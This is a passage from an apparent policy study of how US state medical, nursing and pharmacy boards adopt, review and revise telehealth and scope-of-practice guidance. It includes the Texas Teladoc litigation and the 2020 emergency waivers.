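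The dates suggest that the 2014 model prompted boards to act. Ten boards have a statement dated within 17 months of the federation's vote, with a median lag of seven months. Kentucky's came first, in June 2014, followed by Maine's in September, Washington's in October, and those of Alaska, North Carolina and one of West Virginia's two boards in November. Virginia's followed in February 2015, Colorado's and South Carolina's in August, and the West Virginia osteopathic board's in September.

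Timing doesn't prove copying, however. North Carolina's board revised its statement in 2014 in response to complaints about its earlier text, and the revision was due under the board's own schedule. Louisiana and North Dakota issued statements in March 2014, a month before the vote, so interest was already rising. The table doesn't show whether a board used the model, and the titles are only a weak clue. The titles of the Kentucky, Colorado and Washington statements closely resemble the model's, while the title of Rhode Island's undated guidelines resembles the 2002 title. The number of boards that copied all or part of the model remains unknown.

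The evidence for the 2022 version is thinner. Robeznieks reported that year that Kentucky and Mississippi had already adopted it and that nearly half of the boards planned to consider an update, according to a federation survey. Robin added that some boards take pieces of a model or add to it. *Impact of state telehealth policies on telehealth use among patients* (Yen, Pan and Shih, 2023) put the number of adopting boards at two or more, but based that figure on two news articles from 2022, one of them by Robeznieks. The paper also came out six months after Vermont had adapted the model.

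### Kentucky and Vermont

Kentucky's board issued a telemedicine statement in September 1997 and a board opinion in June 2014, two months after the federation's vote. It was also one of the first boards to adopt the 2022 model. The board knew the text in advance because its executive director, Michael Rodman, had served on the workgroup.

Vermont's board moved more slowly and documented its reasons. It explained the 2014 model to its doctors in an article later posted as Vermont Department of Health's *Federation of State Medical Boards Establishes New Model Policy on Telemedicine* (2016). It noted there that a 2011 state law already required doctors who treated patients electronically to take reasonable steps to confirm the patient's identity, reach a diagnosis by accepted methods and keep a record. The board then adopted its own policy on May 6, 2015, just over a year after the federation's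 vote.

The Vermont Board of Medical Practice approved an updated *Policy on the Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies* on March 1, 2023, ten months after the Federation of State Medical Boards issued its new version and about three years after the pandemic began. The federation's revision took roughly two of those three years.

The Vermont board wrote that it had tried to minimize changes to the model policy because consistency among states is desirable in telemedicine. But it replaced all the licensing exceptions with a description of Vermont's own system. From July 2023, that system allowed an out-of-state doctor to obtain a registration for up to 10 patients over 120 days or a telehealth license for up to 20 patients. The board also omitted the sentences on telephone calls and email, and it rejected any evaluation done solely by online questionnaire, as state law does for a first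 evaluation. A student from Boston at college in Vermont would therefore fall under different licensing rules from those in the model, though the documents otherwise match almost word for word.

Guidance adapted from a national model can be out of date when a state board adopts it, or soon afterward. Vermont's definition of telemedicine keeps the 2014 model's wording, which the federation had since tidied up. It also keeps a footnote that reads only "See Ctel." This refers to the Center for Telehealth and eHealth Law, which the federation had identified in an earlier footnote that Vermont's document lacks. The board also described a temporary registration that ended on June 30, 2023, four months after the board approved the paragraph.

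### Old statements beside new ones

A new federation text replaces the federation's old one, but it does not automatically replace the boards' own statements. In July 2020 the table still listed several board statements that were more than 15 years old. Kentucky's 1997 statement appeared next to its 2014 opinion. Maine's medical board had guidelines from 2014, rulings on remote psychotherapy from 1993 and remote radiology from 1994, and a regional policy on practice across state lines from 1999. Tennessee's medical board had a policy from October 1994 next to a statute and a rule. New Hampshire's guidelines on internet prescribing dated from 2004, although the federation had replaced its own internet guidelines six years before the table appeared.

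A doctor who finds both an old and a new statement from the same board has to work out which one the board would use, and the table gives only titles and dates. The two may not conflict. Maine's ruling on radiology, for example, covers a narrower subject than its guidelines and could agree with them. A listing also doesn't prove that the board still supports a text, because the federation may have kept an old link.

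### What the inventories cannot show

Parts of the table were already out of date when the federation updated it in July 2020. None of its dated statements is later than September 2015. It lists North Carolina's statement under November 2014, although the board amended it in March 2019. For Vermont, it cites only the 1999 regional policy and omits the one the board adopted in 2015. These two errors are easy to find because both boards publish dates, and there may be others. The counts above therefore show only roughly which kinds of text boards used, and they probably understate how many boards had updated their statements.

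A more recent tracker, *States with Episodic and Follow Up Care Licensure Exceptions* (2025), covers only licensing. As of August 2025, it lists exceptions for occasional or follow-up care in 14 states and the District of Columbia. Another 26 states exempt only consultations, and eight have no exception. The table mostly cites statutes. Some of them, such as Alabama's and Alaska's, date from the 2022 legislative session, too close to the federation's vote to attribute them to the model policy.

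Kentucky and Mississippi appear in the consultation-only group, although their boards had adopted the 2022 model, which has broader exceptions. The compilers may have checked statutes and rules but not board statements. They found no exception in North Carolina, for instance, where the board's 2023 statement exempts follow-up care for temporary visitors. A more serious possibility is that the boards adopted exceptions their statutes do not contain. A board can decide not to pursue an out-of-state doctor who treats a visiting patient, but it cannot change the licensing law by issuing a statement. In that case the doctor would be relying on the board's decision not to enforce the law.

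None of these sources records whether doctors read the statements or whether boards used them in investigations. The nearest thing to evidence that state policy affects care is a study by Yen and colleagues of insurance claims for 53,982 patients diagnosed with cancer between March 2020 and March 2021. After adjustment for age, cancer type and other factors, 14.9% of patients used telehealth within a month of diagnosis in states that put conditions on care across state lines, compared with 17.8% in the other states.

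That comparison covers emergency orders, not board statements, and it counts all telehealth visits, including those with a doctor in the patient's own state. Region could also explain much of the difference. About 78% of patients in the stricter states lived in the South, and the researchers could not adjust for region because it overlapped too closely with the policies.

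## How nursing and pharmacy boards write and revise guidance

The medical boards in Kentucky, Vermont and North Carolina wrote telemedicine statements for their whole profession. Nursing boards usually start with a narrower question from a nurse or hospital about whether nurses may perform a particular task, and they answer it with an advisory opinion. The answer can depend on the license, because a registered nurse has a wider scope of practice (the work a license permits) than a licensed practical nurse, who works under supervision. The index published by South Carolina LLR, the state's licensing department, lists dozens of these topics, including ear irrigation and staple removal by practical nurses and intubation by registered nurses. It numbers the opinions but doesn't date them, so a nurse can't tell from the list how old an answer is.

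### Nebraska: opinions on request

Nebraska's nursing board may "issue or decline to issue" nonbinding advisory opinions "if requested" (Nebraska Revised Statutes, *Board; rules and regulations; powers and duties; enumerated*, 2023). The steps below follow Nebraska Health and Human Services' *172 NAC 101* (2006), an edition of the nursing rules that the state has since revised.

1. Someone sends the board a written request. Nurses, employers, consumers and anyone else with an interest may ask, and they may attach research or national standards.
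2. The board's nursing practice consultant, a staff member, checks that the request is clear and complete. If the board has already addressed the issue, the consultant sends the existing opinion.
3. A new question goes on the agenda of the board's practice committee or of the board itself.
4. The committee reviews the literature, consults nurses and organizations as it sees fit, and drafts a recommendation.
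5. The board decides. It writes to the person who asked and publishes any opinion in its newsletter.

Some boards expect more from people who request guidance. In *How to Request an Advisory Opinion*, the Kentucky Board of Nursing tells applicants to supply the existing literature and relevant national standards 45 days before the practice committee meets. A hospital or professional association can do that more easily than an individual nurse.

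Because the board writes opinions in response to questions, it spends its time on subjects that trouble working nurses. But a nurse who asks about a subject the board has already addressed receives the existing opinion, and the committee may never learn that anyone asked. Anyone can request reconsideration at any time, though only someone who already suspects the opinion is wrong is likely to. Nurses who have stopped following an outdated opinion have little reason to write in.

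The Nebraska board also seems to have worked through its existing opinions on its own initiative. Nebraska Board of Nursing's *Nebraska Nursing News* (2011) reported eleven decisions on existing opinions from two meetings that summer. The board revised six, reaffirmed three and retired two, and the newsletter did not connect any of these decisions to a request. By recording reaffirmations, the board also showed that it had reviewed the opinions it left unchanged.

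The board's record of retirements is harder to follow. The two opinions it retired in August 2011 concerned practical nurses caring for women in labor and for gynecology patients. But Nebraska DHHS's *Nursing Advisory Opinions*, a web page of the state's health department, gives December 2016 as the retirement date for both. The board may have revived them in between, the page may have the wrong date, or the withdrawn text may have stayed up for more than five years.

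In April 2016 the board adopted a general decision-making model, which nurses apply to their own questions about scope. A year later it moved to a framework that national nursing organizations had written with the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nurse Licensing Scope of Practice*. Under this approach, nurses assess the patient, the setting and their own competence before deciding whether to provide the care. The department's list of retired opinions has 30 entries, and 16 date from August to December 2016. Unless the list notes otherwise, the board retired each one in favor of the model.

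The board removed a large amount of text that it would otherwise have had to keep current. But nurses lost direct answers, such as the opinion on chest tubes had given, and the framework leaves the judgment and the responsibility with them.

Some subjects still seemed to need their own text. The Nebraska Legislature's *2024 Boards and Commissions* (2024) records that the Nebraska Board of Nursing issued a new opinion on aesthetic nursing in 2021, the year it retired its opinion on cosmetic procedures. The board adopted *Team-Based Nursing Care Services* in July 2018 and revised it in August 2020 and January 2022, much more often than a promise of review every four or five years would require. The board's template now has fields for the dates of adoption, revision and reaffirmation, as in *Approval of Out-of-State Nursing Education Programs* (2026), which the board adopted in August 2026.

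### Washington: opinions on request, with a five-year limit

Washington's nursing board also answers questions, under a rule in force since July 1997. Washington Administrative Code's *Scope of practice* (1997) requires a written question and, if the board refers it to a committee, a draft that the full board considers in public. Each opinion must state that it is for the guidance of the requesting party only, but the board posts its opinions for every nurse to read.

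The Washington State Board of Nursing's internal procedure is far more detailed. Its *Business Meeting Agenda* (2025), the packet for the May 9, 2025 meeting, includes a revised version. The board's own staff and subcommittees can request an opinion, as can nurses, professional bodies and tribes. A staff member, called the lead author, researches the subject and takes it to a subcommittee. The subcommittee recommends whether to proceed, considering any controversy, safety concerns, and changes in technology or law. The full board then votes on whether to have an opinion written. In December 2024, the subcommittee considered a request about fluoroscopy, a form of live X-ray imaging. Staff could not establish whether it fell within nursing, and the subcommittee postponed the request for more research (Washington State Board of Nursing, 2025).

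If the board votes to proceed, the lead author schedules at least two online workshops, although another line in the procedure makes them optional. The author then drafts the opinion, including a legal analysis and a review of the evidence. Reviewers in six roles comment on it, including the executive director and a lawyer from the attorney general's office. After another staff review, the subcommittee agrees on the wording and the board votes a second time. The board held business meetings in January, March and May 2025, so an opinion that needs two votes will take at least two months. Workshops and legal review must usually add much more time.

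Staff described the 2025 changes as aligning the procedure with rule writing. The board gets better consultation but gives up some of the speed that makes a statement attractive. A revision goes through the same drafting and approval steps as a new opinion, so even a small correction takes a lot of staff time. The board had little staff time to spare in spring 2025, when its account was about $329,000 in deficit and it was leaving jobs vacant.

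Questions can prompt Washington to review an opinion, and the responsible subcommittee must also review each one at least every five years and make a recommendation to the board. That limit is longer than North Carolina's four years for medical statements, but it covers opinions nobody asks about, which Nebraska's written procedure does not.

### Texas: the whole set every January

The Texas Board of Nursing promises on its website to review all its position statements annually, and it gives January 2026 as the date of its last review. It made the same promise in the January 2009 edition of its *Board Position Statements*. Readers can check the promise against the history that the board prints at the foot of each statement. The table gives the history for five of them. The first four histories come from a copy of the statements updated to January 2022, and the last comes from the January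 2015 edition of the board's *Position Statements*. Vocational nurse is the Texas term for a practical nurse. Every entry from 2005 onward is for January.

| Statement | Adopted | Revised | Reviewed without revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.1 Orders from physician assistants | January 1994 | 2005, 2006, 2010, 2012, 2016–2018, 2022 | 2007–2009, 2011, 2013–2015, 2019–2021 |
| 15.2 Vocational nurses and pronouncing death | June 1999, by the former vocational nursing board | 2006–2009, 2011–2016, 2018, 2019, 2021 | 2010, 2017, 2022 |
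| 15.3 Vocational nurses and intravenous therapy | June 1995 | September 1999, 2005, 2011, 2012, 2014, 2015, 2018–2020, 2022 | 2006–2010, 2013, 2016, 2017, 2021 |
| 15.4 Educational mobility | January 1989 | January 1992, 2005, 2008, 2015, 2018 | 2006, 2007, 2009–2014, 2016, 2017, 2019–2022 |
| 15.14 Duty of a nurse in any setting | January 2005 | 2007, 2009, 2014 | 2006, 2008, 2010–2013, 2015 |

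These five histories contain 80 of the 81 January entries they would have if the board had kept its promise every time since 2005. The missing entry is January 2020 for the statement on pronouncing death, and the board may have forgotten to print that date. It revised the text on 37 of the 80 occasions and left it unchanged on the other 43.

The earlier dates are much further apart. The statement on educational mobility has no entry between 1992 and 2005, and the one on physician assistants has none for 11 years after its adoption. The board may have reread the statements in those years without printing a date, but annual review probably began only around 2005, which would explain the gaps.

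Texas has also kept to its review schedule better than the North Carolina Medical Board did with the telemedicine review it set for September 2024. This is probably partly because Texas reviews its whole set of guidance in the same month every year, so nobody has to remember a particular text, whereas North Carolina's committee members pick which statements to review.

A date on a statement shows that the board reviewed it, but not how thoroughly. The board revised its statement on pronouncing death in January 2021 and cited the American Heart Association's 2020 resuscitation guidelines, so it seems to have picked up a change in practice quickly. But when it revised its statement on intravenous therapy in January 2022, it still cited the 2016 edition of the national infusion standards, although a new edition had come out in 2021. To show that other boards agreed with its position on long-term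 catheters, the board cited documents from as far back as 1997 and 2000. It had reviewed its own text many times, apparently without checking whether those other boards still held the same view.

Annual review also adds few statements on new subjects. The Texas Board of Nursing had 27 statements in force in January 2015 and 29 in January 2026. The two additions concern workplace violence and artificial intelligence. The board has no statement devoted to telehealth, which it covers in a list of frequently asked questions, according to its *General Nursing Practice Information*. It has sometimes considered a subject and decided against a statement. Its *Workplace and Employment* explains that the board published a draft on nurses' working hours in January 2007, sent it back to an advisory committee that April, and dropped it after concluding that employment matters were outside its jurisdiction.

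### Nursing guidance on telehealth

In 1997, well before most states had written anything for nurses about care at a distance, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing took the position that a nurse who advises a patient by telephone or computer is practicing nursing where the patient is, and therefore needs authority to practice in that state. The council published an updated position paper in 2014. The council preferred to solve the licensing problem with an interstate compact, under which a nurse with a multistate license can practice in every member state.

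On March 12, 2021, a year into the pandemic, the Washington State Board of Nursing, then called the Nursing Care Quality Assurance Commission, adopted an opinion on telehealth for registered and practical nurses. The opinion listed the council's paper among its references. It replaced an undated statement, so readers can't tell from the new opinion how long the earlier one had been in effect.

The 2021 opinion held remote nurses to the same standard of care as nurses at the bedside. It also covered the telepresenter, a nurse or assistant who stays with the patient and helps a distant clinician conduct the visit. State law required nurses to take a training course before treating patients by video, and the board recommended the course for any kind of telehealth. The board deliberately left temporary pandemic waivers out of the opinion, so it did not become outdated when the waivers ended.

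The passage on licensing became the most outdated. It told nurses that they must hold a Washington license to care for patients in the state, with a few exceptions such as limited volunteer work. In July 2023, Washington began to put the nursing compact into effect, which let nurses from other member states treat Washington patients on a multistate license. The board expected to lose about $2.5 million a year in fees as a result. In May 2025, 22 months after the change began, the board's opinion still did not mention the compact, even though licensing is what a nurse working across state lines is most likely to ask about.

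A separate state law, the Uniform Telehealth Act, prompted the board to reopen the subject. The act took effect in June 2024 and lets some out-of-state practitioners treat patients in Washington without a license there. By December 2024 staff were redrafting the opinion, but the act's definition of a practitioner did not appear to include registered or practical nurses, and the board's lawyers were still considering the point. In May 2025 the subcommittee recommended that the board rescind the opinion and publish answers to frequently asked questions instead. It cited confusion between the opinion and the act, and did not mention the compact.

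The proposal reached the board about 11 months after the act took effect, well within the two-year limit for a timely update. Measured from the start of the compact, the lag was at least 22 months, only just within the limit. Staff acted because they noticed the new statute, not because of the five-year review, which was not due until March 2026.

Moving the guidance into a list of questions and answers would make it easier to change, and would also remove it from the procedure for advisory opinions, which includes legal review, two votes and a five-year limit. The board could correct an answer in an afternoon, but the procedure would not require anyone to review it again.

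The board treated advanced practice nurses, who can diagnose and prescribe, differently. Washington State Board of Nursing's *WABON business agenda* (2024), for the January 2025 meeting, listed a telehealth opinion for them among the routine items for approval. According to Washington State Board of Nursing (2025), staff discussed the opinion with the advanced practice subcommittee that May and clarified how the new act applied to temporary care by out-of-state providers. Within a few months, the board was presenting a new opinion to these nurses while preparing to withdraw the old one for all others.

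Other states have put telehealth nursing into binding text. *Professional Boards Standards*, a survey by the Center for Connected Health Policy (CCHP), cites administrative code sections for the nursing boards in Alabama and Alaska. Texas has a rule as well as its list of questions, and in January 2026 the nursing board's proposed amendments to that rule were opposed by ATA Action (2026), the telemedicine lobby that had objected to North Carolina's position on prescribing. South Carolina's index of advisory opinions has no entry for telehealth. A nurse who sees patients by video in several states may therefore have to consult a rule in one, an opinion in another and a web page in a third.

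### Why pharmacy boards rely on rules

A pharmacy board licenses drugstores, hospital pharmacies and often wholesalers, as well as the people who work in them. Its inspectors need requirements they can check on site, such as those for storage temperature, locks and record-keeping. To fine an owner or close a store, the board has to rely on a statute or rule, because it cannot enforce a guidance statement.

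New technology also tends to conflict with an existing prohibition in pharmacy. A nursing board can often answer a question by interpreting a broad description of nursing. But if a rule requires a pharmacist to be on the premises whenever staff dispense drugs, the pharmacy board has to amend the rule, not just interpret it, to allow remote supervision. CCHP's survey describes a Delaware statute under which the pharmacy board, like the nursing board and several others, may adopt or revise rules to make telehealth easier.

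The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy helps pharmacy boards write and revise guidance by publishing a model act and rules. It amends them every year, far more often than the nursing and medical federations revise theirs.

The association revises its model rules every year, but states adopt the changes more slowly. A medical board can adopt a new model policy at its next meeting, while a pharmacy board has to go through formal rule-making to adopt a model rule. By the time it finishes, the association may have amended the model again, leaving the state's new rule out of date.

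### Remote dispensing in North Dakota

A pharmacy board can experiment within a system of rules, as North Dakota's did. Small towns in the state were losing their drugstores, and many could not support a full-time pharmacist. In 2001 the board adopted pilot rules for telepharmacy, in which a trained technician prepares prescriptions at a remote site while a pharmacist elsewhere supervises by video link. The pharmacist checks each prescription before the patient receives it and talks to the patient over the link. North Dakota was the first state to let ordinary community pharmacies operate this way, and the board made the rules permanent in 2003.

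The pilot let the board allow a new practice before it knew exactly how to regulate it, see how the technology worked in real stores, and then finalize the text. Other boards want much the same from a statement, but the pilot rules could also lift the requirement for a pharmacist on site and impose enforceable conditions in its place, which a statement cannot do.

About two years passed between the pilot and the permanent rules, roughly the time Washington's medical board has allowed for rewriting a rule chapter. Patients did not have to wait for the permanent rules, because remote sites could open under the pilot. One weakness of the permanent rules was that the board would have to amend their detailed conditions for video links whenever those conditions no longer suited the equipment.

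### Idaho's general standard

Idaho's pharmacy board took a different course in 2018, when it replaced many of its detailed rules on what pharmacists may do with a general test. A pharmacist deciding whether she may perform a task has to consider three points:

- whether state or federal law expressly prohibits it;
- whether it is consistent with her education, training and experience;
- whether it falls within the standard of care that a reasonable and prudent pharmacist would meet in a similar setting.

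Under the older style of regulation, a pharmacist generally looked for a provision that allowed a task before doing it. In Idaho, she now checks whether any provision forbids it and, if none does, relies on her competence and the standard of care. The board doesn't need to write a new rule before she can use a new device or service that no law prohibits. It kept specific requirements for premises, such as security, because inspectors still need something to check.

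Idaho's test is a binding rule, but it closely resembles the framework that Nebraska's nursing board had adopted as guidance a little earlier. Both boards addressed the upkeep problem by having fewer provisions to update. In 2018, the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy also set up a task force to develop regulations based on standards of care.

Supporters of this approach point out that doctors have always practiced under a general standard and that no board could list every safe use of a pharmacist's training. But a pharmacist can look up in advance what a detailed rule allows, while she may learn the limits of a general standard only when the board decides a complaint. Many pharmacists also work for large chains. An employee can more easily refuse a manager's request to take on a new service if a rule forbids it than if she has to argue that it exceeds her competence.

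Revision lag is almost impossible to measure under a test based on the standard of care, because the wording can stay the same for 20 years while the standard changes. That would count as drift in a text that named a technology, but here the board chose the wording so that its effect would change with practice. A researcher would have to read the board's disciplinary decisions to find out whether regulation had kept up.

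### Which profession kept its guidance more current?

Nursing boards can revise their guidance faster than pharmacy boards, and the better ones do. The Texas board can amend a statement every January, and Nebraska's retired 16 opinions in about five months. Washington's board took up a new telehealth law within a year, although its procedure had become almost as burdensome as rule-making. In pharmacy, North Dakota needed about two years to move from a pilot to permanent rules. Idaho's pharmacy board changed far more at once than any of these nursing boards, but through formal rule-making and after years of accumulating detailed rules.

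More outdated text is visible in nursing than in pharmacy. Washington had an undated telehealth statement and then a passage on licensing that overlooked the compact, and Nebraska's two records of the same retirements differ by more than five years. This is partly because nursing boards that print their dates make their own delays easy to find. Outdated text also does less harm in nursing, because a nurse can depart from an old opinion if she can justify her conduct under the law, whereas an old pharmacy rule binds every pharmacy in the state until the board repeals it.

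The comparison between professions is also weak because the examples are selective. North Dakota and Idaho are well known because they moved early, so they are poor evidence about the pharmacy boards that acted years later or not at all. The nursing examples are also a small selection, and the complete Texas histories cover only five statements. The evidence is better for a comparison within nursing. Texas reviewed its statements every year, while Washington's opinion became outdated on the compact until another law drew attention to it. This comparison is limited too, because the Texas board has never added a telehealth statement.

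## When courts and legislatures overtake board guidance

A board can rewrite its own statements at any time, but courts and legislatures can override them without waiting for the board's next review. Washington's nursing board moved to withdraw its telehealth opinion in 2025 because nurses were confusing it with a new statute. The longest fight of this kind was in Texas. Between 2011 and 2015, the Texas Medical Board issued a letter, an emergency rule and then a permanent rule to try to stop doctors from treating new patients by telephone. Courts blocked all three, and the legislature settled the question in 2017.

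### The letter to Teladoc

Teladoc began operating in Texas in 2005, selling telephone consultations to employers and health plans. Members created an online account with their medical history. When a member asked for a consultation, one of the company's doctors read the file, called, and prescribed a drug if it seemed appropriate. The doctors did not prescribe narcotics or other drugs with a known risk of abuse.

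Two sets of board rules were relevant to this service. A 2003 rule barred doctors from prescribing a dangerous drug before establishing a proper professional relationship with the patient. This required, among other things, reaching a diagnosis through "acceptable medical practices such as" taking a history, examining the patient's mental state and body, and ordering suitable tests. Under the rule, an online or telephone evaluation "by questionnaire" was inadequate. The board's 2010 telemedicine rules covered only technology that let the doctor see and hear the patient in real time. Unless the patient was at an approved medical site, the doctor generally had to see the patient in person first. The 2010 passage on diagnosis closely followed the 2003 one, but the board wrote "including" instead of "such as".

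On June 16, 2011, the board's general counsel, Nancy Leshikar, wrote to Teladoc asserting that the 2003 rule required a face-to-face examination before a doctor could take on a new patient. She accused the company of misrepresentation for advertising otherwise and warned that participating doctors would face discipline. She also sent a copy of the letter to the Texas Medical Association, which had more than 48,000 members.

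Teladoc sued, arguing that the letter was a rule the board had made without notice or comment. Texas law lets people whose rights are threatened by a state agency's rule ask a court to declare the rule invalid. The trial court sided with the board. On December 31, 2014, the Texas Court of Appeals, in *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board*, reversed that decision and declared the board's pronouncements invalid.

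### Why the court called the letter a rule

Texas defines a rule as a state agency's statement of general applicability that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. The board accepted that the letter was an agency statement but argued that it was not generally applicable because the board had addressed it to one company. The court replied that the board's interpretation in the letter would apply to every doctor in Texas, and that sending the letter to the medical association put them all on notice.

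The board also argued that it had only restated its 2003 rule. An agency that repeats an existing rule has not made a new one, so the case depended on the 2003 wording. Teladoc read "such as" as introducing examples, which made a physical examination one acceptable way to reach a diagnosis but not a required step. The board pointed to the "and" before the last item and concluded that a doctor had to perform all four procedures or their equivalent. Teladoc replied that "and" in such a list does not require every item, and quoted a dictionary's example of "such as": "fish such as carp, catfish, and the like".

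The board's own drafting also weakened its case. Its earlier telemedicine rules had said "such as" too, until the board changed the words to "including" in 2010 through formal rule-making. Teladoc argued that the board knew the difference between the two phrases and the proper way to switch them. The court agreed that the letter effectively replaced "such as" with "including" in the 2003 rule. It also found that the board had in effect deleted "by questionnaire" from the sentence about telephone evaluations. With those words in place, the sentence would leave room for a doctor who asked open-ended questions over the phone.

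As a fallback, the board argued that the 2003 rule was at least ambiguous and that courts should defer to a reasonable reading. The court held, in reasoning that applies well beyond telemedicine, that even if both readings were reasonable, a board that adopts one and rejects the other changes what doctors may lawfully do. Federal agencies can issue interpretations without notice and comment, but the Texas legislature defined rules to include statements that interpret law.

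The board argued that this would force it to begin disciplinary proceedings without warning, send a warning without explaining it, or go through rule-making every time it wanted to alert someone to a violation. The court replied that the definition still excluded a wide range of unofficial, tentative or individually directed statements. That is only partly reassuring, because a board that explains why one doctor's conduct breaks a rule also shows how it would read the rule for everyone else.

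The decision does not fully carry over to other states. North Carolina's definition of a rule excludes nonbinding interpretations, so its medical board could probably have published the same reading as a position statement, as long as it did not treat the statement as binding. In Texas, a statement that advises doctors is probably still safe, but one that announces a fixed reading and threatens discipline is not.

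### An unwritten policy in a disciplinary case

Two months earlier, the same court had ruled against the state's pharmacy board over a policy the board had never written down as a rule. Tiana Witcher, a pharmacist licensed in Texas and North Carolina, had sought help for alcohol abuse and entered a monitoring program in North Carolina. She broke some of its terms, and North Carolina suspended her license in April 2010. She moved back to Texas, joined the equivalent program there and found work as a pharmacist.

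The Texas board could discipline her because of the North Carolina suspension. The judge who heard the case for the board found that she had been sober since October 2008 and could practice safely. He or she recommended a five-year probated suspension, which would have let her keep working. The board accepted all of the judge's findings but suspended her Texas license until North Carolina restored her license there. It said it could not let pharmacists work in Texas when another state had taken away their right to practice.

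In *Texas State Board of Pharmacy v. Tiana Jean Witcher*, Chief Justice Jones upheld a trial court's decision to reverse the suspension. The board's published rule listed 15 aggravating and 12 mitigating factors that the board could weigh in choosing a penalty, and discipline in another state was only one of them. By letting that factor decide every case where it appeared, the board had amended the rule without following the required procedure. Its enforcement director had testified repeatedly that individual circumstances did not matter. In earlier cases the board had been more lenient with pharmacists who stole drugs, letting some return to work on probation after a year.

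A dissenting judge stressed that the board's staff had told the members they did not have to suspend Witcher. The majority answered that staff are only one party in such a hearing and that the board's order states its position. That order described a duty, and the board's lawyer could not name a realistic case in which the board would not follow it.

Texas agencies can sometimes announce a general policy while deciding a case, but the court confined this to exceptional circumstances, such as a new question, a new statute, or a problem too varied for any general rule to capture. The question was not new, because the pharmacy board had applied its policy in a 2005 case. The policy could also be written as a general rule, since the board proposed it as a formal rule in March 2012 and adopted it that June, while the litigation over Witcher's license continued.

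The court contrasted the pharmacy board's policy with another Texas agency's penalty guidelines, which the court had earlier held were not a rule. Those guidelines gave staff a structured way to weigh each case but did not dictate the result. Boards can therefore test their own guidance by asking whether a licensee's circumstances can still change the outcome. The distinction may also make softer wording more attractive. For example, the North Carolina Medical Board's change from "must" to "should" in 2023 would make its telemedicine statement harder to attack as a disguised rule.

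### The emergency rule and the permanent rule

The Texas Medical Board responded to the Teladoc decision within 16 days. Its minutes, *Board Meeting* (2015), record an emergency meeting of just over an hour on January 16, 2015. The members present voted unanimously to appeal and to adopt an emergency rule requiring a face-to-face visit or in-person evaluation before a doctor prescribed. The board argued that the court's ruling let doctors prescribe without ever seeing a patient, which it called an imminent peril that could lead to misdiagnosis, drug abuse and antibiotic-resistant infections. It also said the amendment only clarified existing requirements, much the same claim the court had just rejected.

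The executive director told the same meeting that, during the litigation, the board had been barred only from taking final disciplinary action, and only against Teladoc. The board had continued to enforce its reading through investigations. A doctor could therefore have been investigated under a text that the appeal court later declared invalid.

In February a state court suspended the emergency rule, finding no imminent peril either in January or at the time of its ruling. The board had a hard case to make because Teladoc had been operating for about ten years. Meanwhile, the board went through formal rule-making and adopted a permanent version, effective June 3, on April 10, 2015, 100 days after the appeal court's decision. Judging by this timetable, the board could have adopted a formal rule in a few months instead of spending three and a half years defending a letter.

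### The antitrust injunction

Teladoc and two of its doctors then sued, arguing that the permanent rule broke antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. On May 29, 2015, five days before the rule was due to take effect, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked it while the case went on (*Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board*, 2015).

Judge Robert Pitman first considered whether the rule would harm competition. Teladoc presented evidence that the average visit cost $145 at a doctor's office and $1,957 at an emergency room, compared with about $40 for one of its consultations. Roughly half of its patients had no regular doctor, and Texas was short of doctors, especially in rural areas. Pitman concluded that the rule would probably raise prices and reduce access to care.

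He then asked whether better care justified the harm. The board relied mainly on doctors' accounts of individual patients whom Teladoc had treated badly, and Teladoc answered with accounts from satisfied patients. The board also said a California study of Teladoc had found that telephone consultations could lead to misdiagnosis and more follow-up care. One of the study's two researchers, Ateev Mehrotra, testified that the board had presented hypotheses from the introduction as findings. For the three conditions that Teladoc treated most often, 6% of its calls had led to follow-up care, compared with 13% of office visits and 20% of emergency room visits.

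Those figures show that the board misdescribed a main piece of its evidence after a formal rule-making process in which Teladoc and others could comment. They do not prove that telephone care was as good, because people with milder problems may be more likely to call. The ruling was also preliminary. The board chose not to dispute at that stage that its members had acted together, and it did not claim states' usual immunity from antitrust law. Pitman warned that his opinion should be read with those limits in mind.

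A board's claim to that immunity had weakened three months earlier, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* on February 25, 2015. The board, made up mostly of practicing dentists, had sent letters ordering non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The court held that when people active in a market control the board that regulates it, the board is immune only if it acts under a clearly stated state policy and the state actively supervises its decisions. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision and be able to veto or change it.

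Many boards would struggle to meet that condition when they issue statements. In Washington, for example, the Secretary of Health can comment on the medical commission's statements but cannot veto them. Practitioners hold most seats on most boards. A statement that only advises is unlikely to restrain competition much, so the main risk comes from letters and statements that boards back with threats. But formal rule-making does not remove the risk. Texas's permanent rule went through the notice and comment that the 2011 letter had lacked, and a court still blocked it.

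### The legislature's answer in 2017

The board appealed on the immunity question but withdrew the appeal in October 2016. In May 2017 the Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 1107, which removed the general requirement for an earlier in-person visit. A doctor could now take on a new patient by video, or by telephone if the doctor had relevant medical records or images to review. The telephone option resembled Teladoc's existing service. Teladoc dropped its lawsuit later that year.

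The same statute barred the board from adopting rules that held telemedicine to a higher standard of care than in-person treatment. Before the dispute, the board could have loosened or tightened its position on telephone care with any well-drafted rule, but afterwards only the legislature could restore the requirement the board had fought for.

### Emergency waivers in 2020

In March 2020 governors began to override board rules and guidance alike. Most states have an emergency law that lets the governor suspend statutes and rules that would hinder the response to a disaster. Governors used these powers to let doctors and nurses licensed in other states treat local patients and to lift limits on remote care. In some states the legislature made such changes through temporary laws, or a health department or board granted waivers under its existing powers. An order signed in a day could override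 a conflicting rule that a board had spent two years writing.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott approved the medical board's request to suspend limits in state law so that doctors could take on new patients by telephone alone. Nine years earlier, the board had threatened to discipline doctors for doing much the same.

Where existing rules or guidance already allowed telehealth, officials could point to them. On March 12, 2020, DC Health reminded practitioners in the District of Columbia, in its *Guidance on the Use of Telehealth* (2020), that they could establish a relationship with a new patient through real-time telehealth, and cited the medical board's regulation. North Carolina's medical board left its telemedicine statement unchanged for a similar reason.

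Statements had never bound anyone, so they needed no formal suspension, but they could still cause confusion. A nurse who read that she needed a local license might not have known that the governor's order had temporarily lifted the requirement. Washington's nursing board had avoided this problem by leaving the waivers out of its 2021 opinion.

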